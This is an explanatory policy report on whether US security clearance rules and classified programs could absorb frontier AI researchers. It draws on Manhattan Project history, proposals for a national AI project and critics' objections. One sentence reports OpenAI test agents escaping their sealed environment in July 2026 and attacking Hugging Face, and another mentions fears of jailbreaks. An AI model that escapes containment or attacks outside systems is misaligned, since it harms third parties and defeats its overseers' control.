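# Could frontier AI researchers be moved into classified government programs?

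## Security clearances, classified programs and the people who build frontier AI

A security clearance is a US government decision that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information up to a stated level. Millions of soldiers, civil servants and contractors hold one. Frontier AI researchers, the scientists and engineers who design and train the most capable AI models, have mostly never needed one because they work at private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, on research that the government has not classified.

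In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas. Such a program would need experienced AI researchers, nearly all of whom work for companies. Whether the government could clear them, and whether they would join, depends in part on vetting rules that are much older than the AI industry.

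### How a person gets a clearance

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency or a company with a classified contract has to sponsor them for a job that requires one. Officials start by rating the job. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for January to March 2026, from the Performance Accountability Council, which leads vetting reform across agencies, describes a tool that determines a position's risk and sensitivity from its duties. A researcher at a company with no classified work has no position that requires a clearance, and so cannot enter the process.

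The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. For decades this was Standard Form 86. Agencies collected the first copies of its replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in early 2026, and the council wants every agency to use the new form by September 2027. At this point an agency can also make a preliminary determination by checking the most informative records first. If those records raise no concerns, the candidate can start work before the full inquiry ends.

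The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does most background investigations. Its investigators search records and, for the higher levels, interview the candidate and people who know them. Top Secret investigations averaged 57 days by the end of March 2026, though that figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and all the steps before and after the investigation.

Next comes adjudication, in which officials decide whether to grant the clearance. They weigh the file against 13 guidelines that the Director of National Intelligence put into force in 2017:

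- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behavior, personal conduct, criminal conduct and psychological conditions
- finances, alcohol and drugs
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Each guideline names conduct that raises a concern and circumstances that reduce it, such as the passage of time or repayment of a debt. Adjudicators are supposed to judge the whole person and resolve any remaining doubt against the candidate. Some agencies add a polygraph test. A growing number of agencies let software approve files that show little or no risk, but the rules the council describes cover Secret-level cases and certain unclassified positions of trust. It mentions none for Top Secret, so a human adjudicator would probably decide a researcher's case at that level.

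A favorable clearance decision makes a person eligible to see classified information but doesn't entitle them to any particular secret. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the person needs it for their job, a test known as need-to-know. Of all the rules, this one is probably the most foreign to AI companies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who say anybody with access to the code could see the technical details behind many projects. Security there may be tightening. According to one of those sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security work in August 2026, and in October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom the Justice Department accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive conference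 room. Tighter controls inside a company are still much less strict than need-to-know, under which a researcher may never learn what another team is training.

Agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. They now use continuous vetting, in which automated checks flag events such as an arrest or bankruptcy soon after they happen. Quarterly requests for the old reinvestigations fell from 7,716 to 100 in the year to March 2026. By then, the government had enrolled about 74 percent of the people it intends to cover with continuous vetting.

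### Secret, Top Secret and beyond

A 2009 executive order sets three levels of classification according to the harm a leak would do to national security. Confidential, now the least important, is for information whose release would cause damage, Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

Two further kinds of restriction apply in addition to these levels. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is intelligence that agencies hold in separate compartments to protect their sources and methods. A person with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to enter a compartment and can read the material only in specially secured rooms. People call the combination Top Secret/SCI and often treat it as the highest clearance. Special access programs place similar restrictions on things other than intelligence, usually weapons and technology. The heads of the Pentagon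 and a handful of other departments can create these programs, and each program keeps its own list of the people admitted. The Air Force developed its first stealth fighter in a special access program.

The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own clearance system. Its Q clearance requires roughly the same investigation as Top Secret and gives access to the most sensitive information about nuclear weapons. Unusually, the Atomic Energy Act makes that information secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no government connection.

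AI has no equivalent. The 2009 order lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A model that a company trains with its own money does not become classified merely because it is dangerous. To classify it, the government would need a contract, a purchase, some other form of control, or a new law. Proposals for a classified AI program tend to skip this step, but it affects staffing, because researchers whose work is about to be classified under a contract can see the change coming and leave first.

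### Three degrees of moving researchers in

Much disagreement about whether researchers could be moved into a classified program comes from people picturing very different versions of the move.

The mildest arrangement is cleared support, in which a few cleared employees help agencies run finished models on classified networks while the company goes on training its models in the unclassified part of its business. This already happens, and Anthropic announced a set of Claude models for national security agencies in June 2025. The employees need Secret or Top Secret clearances, depending on the network, and access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) if the customer is an intelligence agency. The company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's approval to do classified work. Its most senior executive must also be vetted before it can get one.

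In a classified company lab, the staff would keep their employer, their offices and presumably their pay, but the models and training methods would become classified, and every researcher who worked with them would need a clearance. The likely level is Top Secret, because advocates of secrecy argue that losing a frontier model to a rival state would do exceptionally grave damage to national security, which is the standard for Top Secret. Fewer people would need access to SCI, mainly those who compare the company's work with intelligence on foreign laboratories or test models on intelligence material. The government could instead choose Secret so that more people could be cleared, but it would then be conceding that the material is less sensitive than advocates claim.

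A government project goes furthest, with research and training taking place in a facility that the government owns or directs, perhaps a national laboratory. The work would most naturally require Top Secret/SCI clearance or be placed in a special access program, and the Energy Department would probably require a Q clearance if it hosted the project. Researchers might also have to change employers, move to another city and accept a different salary.

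Under all three, the ordinary rule that only US citizens can hold a clearance applies.

### How many people this concerns

Anthropic has the firmest public headcount. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to the registration statement for its share offering, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) summarizes. That total includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Google and Meta publish company-wide headcounts, which are little help in estimating the size of the units that train frontier models.

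A rough estimate is still possible. If between a quarter and half of Anthropic's staff do technical work on the models (research, data, evaluation, and the software and hardware used for training), that is roughly 1,300 to 2,650 people. If the other four companies are of similar size, the total is something like 6,500 to 13,000. Both assumptions are guesses, and the true figure could easily be half or double that. The total also includes people outside the United States, since Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London.

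The group that designs and leads training runs is much smaller, and nobody publishes its size. Author lists give a loose upper limit. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) lists more than 500 people, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) more than 3,000, but these lists include anyone who contributed data, tests or infrastructure, and companies differ in whom they credit. It seems plausible that each company has 100 to 300 people whose departure would noticeably slow its next model, or 500 to 1,500 in all. This estimate is a judgment rather than a count, and even the low end could be too high if a few dozen people at each company make most of the important decisions.

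The line between researcher and support staff is also moving. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes an amended filing in which Anthropic said that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing that work. Someone who supervises a hundred AI agents sees much of what the company knows, which can matter more for clearance purposes than a job title.

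These figures suggest how many clearances each arrangement would take. Cleared support would need perhaps a few dozen per company and a few hundred across the industry. A classified company lab could need several hundred to a few thousand at a single company, depending on how well the company can restrict access to its secrets. If everyone with access to the code can see everything, they would all need clearances, as would many of the people who maintain the computers. A government project might recruit only some or all of the 500 to 1,500 people who lead training, and fill the remaining posts from contractors and national laboratories whose staff already hold clearances. It could therefore need fewer new clearances than a classified company lab, even though the demands on each researcher would be far greater.

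The government has few people of its own to start with. The Commerce Department's small center for testing AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

### Where policy stood in early December 2026

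The Trump administration's approach to the companies has so far been voluntary. On September 29, 2026, the President and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the President's preferred term for AI. The accord created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised technical controls on their models (including controls against hacking), an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee it all (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method.

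Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it.

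The force's leaders include, perhaps by coincidence, two officials who set federal vetting policy. The Director of National Intelligence sets it for everyone with access to the most sensitive information, and the director of the Office of Personnel Management sets it for the rest of the federal workforce. Both have the authority to write a faster or looser clearance route for AI researchers if the administration ever wanted one.

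Nothing in the force's public agenda points toward a classified program yet. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, first reported that the force adopted its charter on October 15. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, lists its initial tasks: a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, a working group on the accord, and a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. The force will not act as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. In remarks to CNBC, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton called super intelligence "a national security issue" and rejected a pause in development. Both positions are compatible with a classified program, but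 his comparisons were to aviation and financial markets, industries that the government regulates and leaves in private hands.

On December 3, members of the force met the signatories. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in its place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that came out of the meeting. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting controls on its models. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and its board committee should aim to have met. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, contains nothing about giving researchers clearances or moving them.

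There appears to be no public plan to bring frontier researchers into classified work beyond cleared support, though this is far from proof that no plan exists. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that the administration and the companies were working together on secret safety measures, and lawmakers were already complaining that the administration's AI strategy was "ad-hoc".

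## The case that a classified AI project could be staffed

People outside the administration have been outlining a classified AI project since 2024. They write mostly about espionage, data centers and competition with China, but they also state or imply who would join, on what terms, and what would happen to those who failed vetting.

### What the proposals would ask of researchers

The best-known sketch comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The chapter *IV. The Project* is more a forecast than a recommendation. Aschenbrenner expects some shock, such as a model that hacks critical systems or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies, to alarm the US government in 2026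 or 2027. Congress would then fund a national effort, and the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge into it (the quotation marks are his).

Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could join a classified project without becoming government employees. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government. But a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in the kind of secured rooms that intelligence agencies use. They would face "extreme vetting" and constant monitoring, and would have less freedom to leave. He admits that the site would lack the comforts of San Francisco, but he expects the same small circle of colleagues to gather there and to see going as a duty.

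The size of that team matters to his case. In his chapter on security, Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands of people across the companies have access to the most important secrets, but perhaps only dozens at each company need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail. The government could vet and monitor those dozens closely. He gives no source for either number, and a frontier model combines many breakthroughs, so more people would need detailed knowledge in total. Even so, his team of a few hundred is not far from the low end of the 500 to 1,500 people who plausibly lead training across the five companies.

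He also answers the objection that strict security would slow research. A company that imposes it alone falls behind its competitors, but if every company accepts a slowdown of, say, 10 percent, none loses ground to the others and the country keeps its lead over China. The same logic would apply to staff, since a researcher who dislikes the restrictions at one company can move to a laxer one, but a merger of all the leading companies would remove that option within the United States.

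His timing may still prove right, though the first evidence is unfavorable. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, which is close to the kind of warning he had in mind. Since then, the administration's main steps have been the voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers staffing in more detail. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which had earlier written a report on AI risk for the State Department, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists, most of them unnamed. They want investigators to examine where a researcher's relatives live and where the researcher has traveled, and to monitor communications, inspecting personal phones and laptops if necessary. They accept that this forces a "direct trade-off between security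 and technical bench depth". A senior researcher at one company told them that well over half of frontier researchers are foreign-born and that a fairly high share are Chinese nationals. That is one person's impression, but it explains why the brothers don't want to rely on the ordinary clearance system.

They would change that system in two ways. First, the government would greatly expand the Limited Access Authorization, a rare permission that lets a non-citizen with unusual skills see some classified information. The authorization doesn't cover Top Secret material, so the government would probably have to raise that limit too. Second, private firms would carry out faster background checks, which an executive order would recognize as grounds for access. The same order would let companies dismiss people who failed the checks without being sued for wrongful termination. The brothers propose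 a public-private partnership in which officials supervise security and the companies do the research, because most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run such a project day to day.

They also recommend building new sites far from large cities, where eavesdropping is harder. They concede that some researchers would refuse to live there under surveillance, but suspect that many of the best would go anyway, because these researchers see their work as "a calling rather than a job" and would hate to be left behind. There is a little evidence for this. During a visit to one company, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and urged him to recommend nationalization. But people who confide in security investigators are not a representative sample.

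People inside the companies have also discussed withdrawing to a protected site. According to Fortune (2025), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would need protection once they had created AGI, but that entering the bunker would be "optional". Aschenbrenner's version would give researchers much less choice about whether to go.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) gives less detail on staffing. The first of its 32 recommendations was for a "Manhattan Project-like program," as MeriTalk reported. The commissioners asked for long-term contracts and money for AI, cloud and data center companies, along with priority access to supplies. They left whoever ran the program to decide who would do the research and who would clear the researchers.

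Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, proposes a narrower arrangement in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He would leave low-risk models alone and require safety tests and some secrecy for models of intermediate risk. People working on high-risk models would need federal vetting, a clearance and continuous security training, and would be covered by a program to detect insider threats. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary. His plan amounts to a classified company lab, and researchers who couldn't get a clearance, or didn't want one, could work on less dangerous systems. That option would be less useful to frontier researchers, because the most capable models are the most likely to meet his tests for high risk, which include autonomous decision-making, strategic planning and potential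 military use.

These proposals make a better case together than separately. A project could start with a few hundred people, keep them on company payrolls, relax the rules for non-citizens and rely on researchers' desire to take part. If the companies merged, the project would also include the usual rivals for staff. The case lacks evidence that these researchers would agree to join, so its advocates look to the 1940s for it.

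### How the Manhattan Project found and cleared its scientists

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Army General Leslie Groves ran it from September 1942, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

Oppenheimer recruited largely through personal contact. His letter of appointment, dated February 25, 1943, and reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, allowed him to show it to people he hoped to hire if they kept it secret. In an earlier planning letter, he marked the men he considered essential and noted that three group leaders were citizens with at least the "two-bit" clearance, apparently slang for a minimum level of vetting. He vouched for two of them himself before the full investigation, which he said he was sure would bear him out.

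The scientists could also bargain. The Army planned to make them officers, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists from the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected. Bacher's letter accepting his post at Los Alamos was also his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became a military one. The Army never carried out the plan, and the University of California remained the scientists' employer. Oppenheimer also persuaded Groves to relax need-to-know rules inside the laboratory so that scientists from different groups could discuss the whole problem at a weekly meeting.

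Many of the Manhattan Project's leading figures came from countries at war with the United States. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, had lost his university post in Germany in 1933 because his mother came from a Jewish family. Edward Teller was Hungarian. Enrico Fermi, an Italian whose wife was Jewish, led the team that produced the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and didn't become an American citizen until 1944. A 1940 US Army intelligence report had called him a Fascist and advised against employing him on secret work. It also wrongly called Leo Szilard pro-German. Szilard was a Hungarian Jewish refugee and one of the first people to see that a bomb was possible. Fermi and Szilard both worked on the project anyway.

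Groves never trusted Szilard. In 1942 he drafted a letter to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien, but the Secretary of War declined to send it. In July 1945, while Szilard was circulating a petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser about a meeting the two had discussed in 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* explains that he hoped to find grounds for a criminal charge.

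Oppenheimer's clearance best supports the optimists. He had relatives and friends in the Communist Party, and in Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, General Groves recalls security officers reporting that they "could not and would not clear him". Oppenheimer was already running the laboratory when Groves settled the matter. According to Groves's account, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, Groves read the original evidence, judged that Oppenheimer's value outweighed the risk, and on July 20, 1943, ordered his clearance "without delay", calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

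A president could probably give a similar order today, because the president has final authority over access to classified information. An ordinary official could not easily do so, since the present guidelines tell adjudicators to resolve doubt against the candidate. At the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's access to secrets, Groves said he would not clear him under the law then in force. When Groves handed the program over to David Lilienthal, its first civilian head, after the war, he also warned him that some of the people Groves had hired might not be loyal, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

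Britain's contribution shows what can go wrong when one government relies on another's vetting. After Roosevelt and Churchill reached an agreement in August 1943, about two dozen scientists joined Los Alamos as part of a British mission, and Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared them. Britain gave Otto Frisch, an Austrian-born physicist, citizenship within days so that he could travel. Also in the mission was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and a Communist. The British security service had received a report of his politics in 1934 but judged the risk acceptable. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the plutonium bomb and confessed only in 1950.

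Citizenship would not have been a reliable test of whom to trust at Los Alamos. Fuchs's spying is the obvious argument against opening a secret program to foreign scientists, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed secrets from Los Alamos to Moscow, were both born in New York.

### Those who declined or left

Few leading scientists turned the project down. Lise Meitner, the Austrian physicist who had helped explain nuclear fission, refused an invitation to join the British team in 1943, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Franco Rasetti, a former colleague of Fermi's, also refused on moral grounds. Rabi declined to become Oppenheimer's deputy, partly because he thought radar mattered more to winning the war and partly because he disliked the idea of a bomb as the culmination of three centuries of physics. He did agree to visit as a consultant.

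Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience before the end of the war. He had been allowed in without taking British or American citizenship, another exception to the rules. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, he asked to go home. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying, and although he could show that parts of it were false, he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, almost everyone else stayed. This is encouraging for advocates of a classified AI project, because the work, loyalty to colleagues and the isolation of the site kept scientists there even after their original reason for coming had gone.

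### How well the comparison holds

AI is often compared to nuclear weapons, but scholars have seldom applied the comparison to recruitment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and groups them into four areas: early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Staffing isn't one of the four, though it could come under early development. This gap matters because the conditions that helped Groves recruit were specific to his time.

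The clearest difference from the Manhattan Project is the war. Congress declared war in December 1941, and young men who didn't work on something essential could expect the Army to draft them. The Army assigned more than a thousand drafted scientists and technicians to work at Los Alamos in uniform. The United States has no draft now and is not at war with China. Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers imagine that a crisis would come first, which makes their prediction more plausible but also conditional on that crisis.

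Groves also faced no private competitor. In 1943 nobody could make a living selling atomic energy, and most of the physicists Oppenheimer wanted were at universities or in other war laboratories. Groves did have to compete with the radar work at MIT, but the government paid for that too and could decide which project had priority. President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific discovery with AI, to the Manhattan Project in his order launching it, CAFE reported. But the program relies on companies' resources, and a commentary in the South China Morning Post describes the government as a tenant where it used to be an owner. In the 1940s, the commentary says, the state seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents.

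Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending in 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of annual federal discretionary spending. They conclude that the government couldn't easily pay for a classified project by itself and would need to promise private investors a return. The government would therefore need the companies' cooperation to get the computers as well as the staff.

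The refugees' motives are even harder to reproduce. Bethe, Fermi and Szilard had fled governments that persecuted them or their families, and they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Michael Posner of New York University's business school describes this race as the scientists' original rationale, though he adds that they had misgivings almost from the start. Some of today's Chinese-born researchers may feel similarly about the government in Beijing. But most came to study or work, and many have parents and siblings in China. The Harris brothers themselves stress that the authorities there can threaten these relatives. Joining a project aimed at beating China would be more dangerous for these researchers than for their colleagues, and the project would also treat them as more of a security risk.

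Pay was less of an obstacle to recruiting in 1943, because Los Alamos roughly matched its scientists' previous salaries and academic salaries were modest. Some early Anthropic employees could soon hold shares worth more than $100 million. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would maintain researchers' salaries by keeping them on company payrolls, but the value of their shares would depend on whether the company could still sell its best models. Large fortunes could also make recruiting easier, since people who no longer need money can choose work they consider important.

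The comparison with nuclear physicists gives the optimists more support on secrecy. Physicists in 1939 were used to publishing everything, and Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold results. He eventually withheld his measurements on graphite, a material that can sustain a reactor's chain reaction. Aschenbrenner credits this silence with leading the German program to pursue the wrong approach, though historians disagree about how much it mattered. AI researchers also used to publish openly, but the leading companies have already stopped publishing most of their advances, and their staff have accepted this. Moving to state secrecy would therefore be a smaller change for them than it was for Fermi, though they would face harsher penalties for leaking, since the government can imprison them and a company can sue them.

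Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear nonproliferation, challenged the wider analogy in a September 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, an online publication on national security. She points out that a president who controls nuclear weapons has won an election and can be impeached, whereas the heads of AI companies answer to investors. This criticism strengthens the case for a government project, since Aschenbrenner also objects to letting chief executives control such a powerful technology. But Gibbons prefers oversight and regulation of every company, which would not require researchers to move.

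Her objection about custody is stronger. The military keeps nuclear weapons under guard and tries to ensure that nobody can use them without authorization, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as possible. A classified project would have to keep its best models from most customers, at least for a time, which would cut the revenue that pays for researchers and computers. Aschenbrenner answers that civilian uses would follow once the danger had passed, as Boeing built airliners after its bombers. That may satisfy patient investors, but it offers less to engineers who joined a company to make products.

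Gibbons also recalls that Albert Einstein said his biggest regret was signing the 1939 letter that warned Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. AI researchers have that example, which Oppenheimer's recruits did not, and some already resign publicly over the dangers of their work. Those resignations could mean that a classified project would struggle to hire, or that some researchers would welcome a government that took the danger seriously.

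Despite these objections, in a war or an emergency that researchers believed was as serious, a determined government could probably assemble several hundred of them, including some whom the normal process would reject. But the Harris brothers want construction to start well before any such emergency, because secure data centers take years to build. The government could build the site first and recruit later, but it would be committing the money without knowing whether enough researchers would come.

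## The case that a classified project would lose the people it needs

Opponents of a classified project doubt that the government would get enough of the people who make frontier models, or their best work. Some cite the size of the industry, and others cite how easily researchers can leave.

### An industry too big to take over

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the AI policy group Convergence Analysis, replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024. They think a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic because AI had already attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people, and was spreading through the whole economy. No government has nationalized an industry like that. Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, too much for the government to buy. Cheng and Katzke find it more plausible that the government would take over only the units that train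 models, but the parent companies have built their long-term plans around those units, and shareholders would fight. They also expect policymakers to worry that a takeover would end the competition that gave the United States its lead.

They predict "soft nationalization", in which officials gradually add controls such as inspections, board seats and limits on customers, and take ownership only as a last resort. The possible controls include mandatory clearances for key researchers, restrictions on foreign travel and, at the extreme, government employment, which they say would involve conscription. Their argument therefore counts against a government project much more than against a classified company lab. In one of their scenarios, set in 2029, Chinese advances in autonomous weapons lead Washington to require clearances at companies that stay private. They don't estimate how many researchers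 would qualify or agree.

The size of the industry is also a weaker objection to staffing a classified project than to government ownership, since a project could take only the 500 to 1,500 people who plausibly lead training and leave everyone else where they are. One reader objected that Cheng and Katzke treated AI as an ordinary technology, and that a sufficiently frightened government would get around the legal and economic obstacles. Cheng and Katzke replied that alarm in Washington would probably build over several years, leaving time to try milder controls first. Events since then have been closer to their forecast than to Aschenbrenner's.

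### Cowen on the limits of government power

One of those milder controls directly affected researchers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount. Officials feared a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*, the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. Some of those foreign employees had created and maintained the models, as Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Anthropic's engineers now rely on Claude to write most of their code, so losing access to the best version would make their jobs harder, even on projects unrelated to national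 security.

The economist Tyler Cowen responded in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026) by listing constraints on the government. The government needs the AI companies to stay in business and wants their share offerings to go reasonably well. The order made it much harder for the companies to recruit foreigners, who he says are a significant share of their best staff, naming Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy. He also says the government cannot nationalize the companies and then run them effectively.

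The post gives no reason for that last claim, but Cowen had offered several in a March column. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argued that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. Cowen sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, as he discloses in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*.

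His case is strongest on recruitment. A foreign researcher choosing between an American company and one elsewhere now knows that the US government can shut them out of their own work overnight. His three examples are weaker evidence, because clearance rules depend on citizenship and a foreign-born US citizen can hold a clearance. He also calls a "U.S. citizens only" rule unenforceable. That is a fair criticism of a rule for a product with a vast number of users, but a secure site can check everyone who enters.

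His doubts about government management apply to a project that officials run themselves. Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers prefer company-run projects, which address part of his objection about pay, but his worry about bureaucracy would still apply to those projects' security rules.

### How a few departures could spread

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier company, gives the fullest account of how a company might lose its staff. The essay followed a dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to change Anthropic's terms of service. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk.

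In jhallard's view, a frontier company differs from a steel mill because nobody has a reliable recipe for its product. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of particular researchers, each expert in a narrow area, so one can't easily replace another. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers are free to change employers. Many already have $10 million or more, and care more about the company's mission and interesting problems than about another raise.

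The essay then describes an imaginary company whose government customer forces it to retrain a model that refuses certain military requests. Employees stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves, and the new version takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people resign within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. Managers have to reorganize the teams that lost people. Investors become nervous, the company needs government loan guarantees, and the guarantees come with classified work. Clearance requirements then divide the staff into people who can discuss that work and people who can't. The share price falls, so employees who came for the money leave too. The government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

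jhallard calls this a thought experiment and admits to inventing the details. It also depends on staff and customers having rivals to go to, and the merger Aschenbrenner expects would leave none in the United States, though researchers could still go abroad or work on models that anyone can download. Nearly everyone stayed at Los Alamos, but that was in wartime.

There is some evidence that hiring talented people isn't enough. Meta offered researchers from rival companies packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, according to jhallard, still hadn't caught up with the leading companies by early 2026. Meta is only one company, and its failure could have had other causes. jhallard's point that nobody can force a researcher to "sprint 80 hours a week" is harder to dismiss, because a clearance office can count the people who join but can't measure how hard they try.

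### Counting the staff

A simple calculation makes these arguments easier to compare:

**Staff available = N × c × p × w**

N is the number of researchers the project wants, and c is the share of them who are citizens or otherwise eligible under the rules. Of those eligible, p is the share who pass vetting. Of those who pass, w is the share who accept the job.

Suppose the project wants 1,000 researchers, half of them are eligible, 90 percent of the eligible pass vetting, and 60 percent of those accept. All four numbers are assumptions for illustration. They leave 500 people after the citizenship rule, 450 after vetting and 270 who join:

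1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 270

Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred could be about that size. On the same assumptions, a project that needed 500 people would have to approach about 1,850, which is more than the highest estimate of the number who lead training at all five companies. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | c | p | w | Staff from 1,000 |
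|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 270 |
| The government admits more non-citizens | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 405 |
| A crisis persuades more people to join | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 405 |
| Everyone passes vetting | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 300 |
| Half as many accept | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 135 |

On these assumptions, the project would gain only 30 people if every candidate passed vetting, while a change in the citizenship rule or in researchers' willingness to join could add or remove well over 100. Vetting would rank higher among these factors if frontier researchers failed it far more often than one in ten.

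### Where the calculation misleads

The effect of the 730 people in the example not joining depends on the arrangement. A government project would have failed to hire them, but they could go on working for their companies if private frontier research remained legal. A classified company lab would lose nearly three-quarters of its team, because the 730 would be existing employees who had to leave or move to other work.

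The shares also depend on one another. Suppose the government raises c from 0.5 to 0.8, making 300 non-citizens eligible. At the example's rates, 162 of them would join. But many have close relatives abroad, which makes vetting harder, and some will distrust a government that has only just made them eligible. If half pass vetting and 40 percent of those accept, only 60 would join. Citizens' choices could change too, since a researcher whose closest collaborators can't get in has less reason to go.

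The number of researchers who join also doesn't show whether a project has the particular people it needs. If a project needs ten specific researchers, each with the example's 27 percent chance of joining, and they decide separately, the chance of getting all ten is about two in a million. If each of the ten posts has ten different candidates, the chance of filling every post is about 64 percent. A project's success therefore depends heavily on how replaceable the best researchers are, which outsiders can't easily judge. In practice colleagues follow one another, so a project might get most of a team or almost none of it. The government can also make exceptions for the people it wants most, as Groves did for Oppenheimer.

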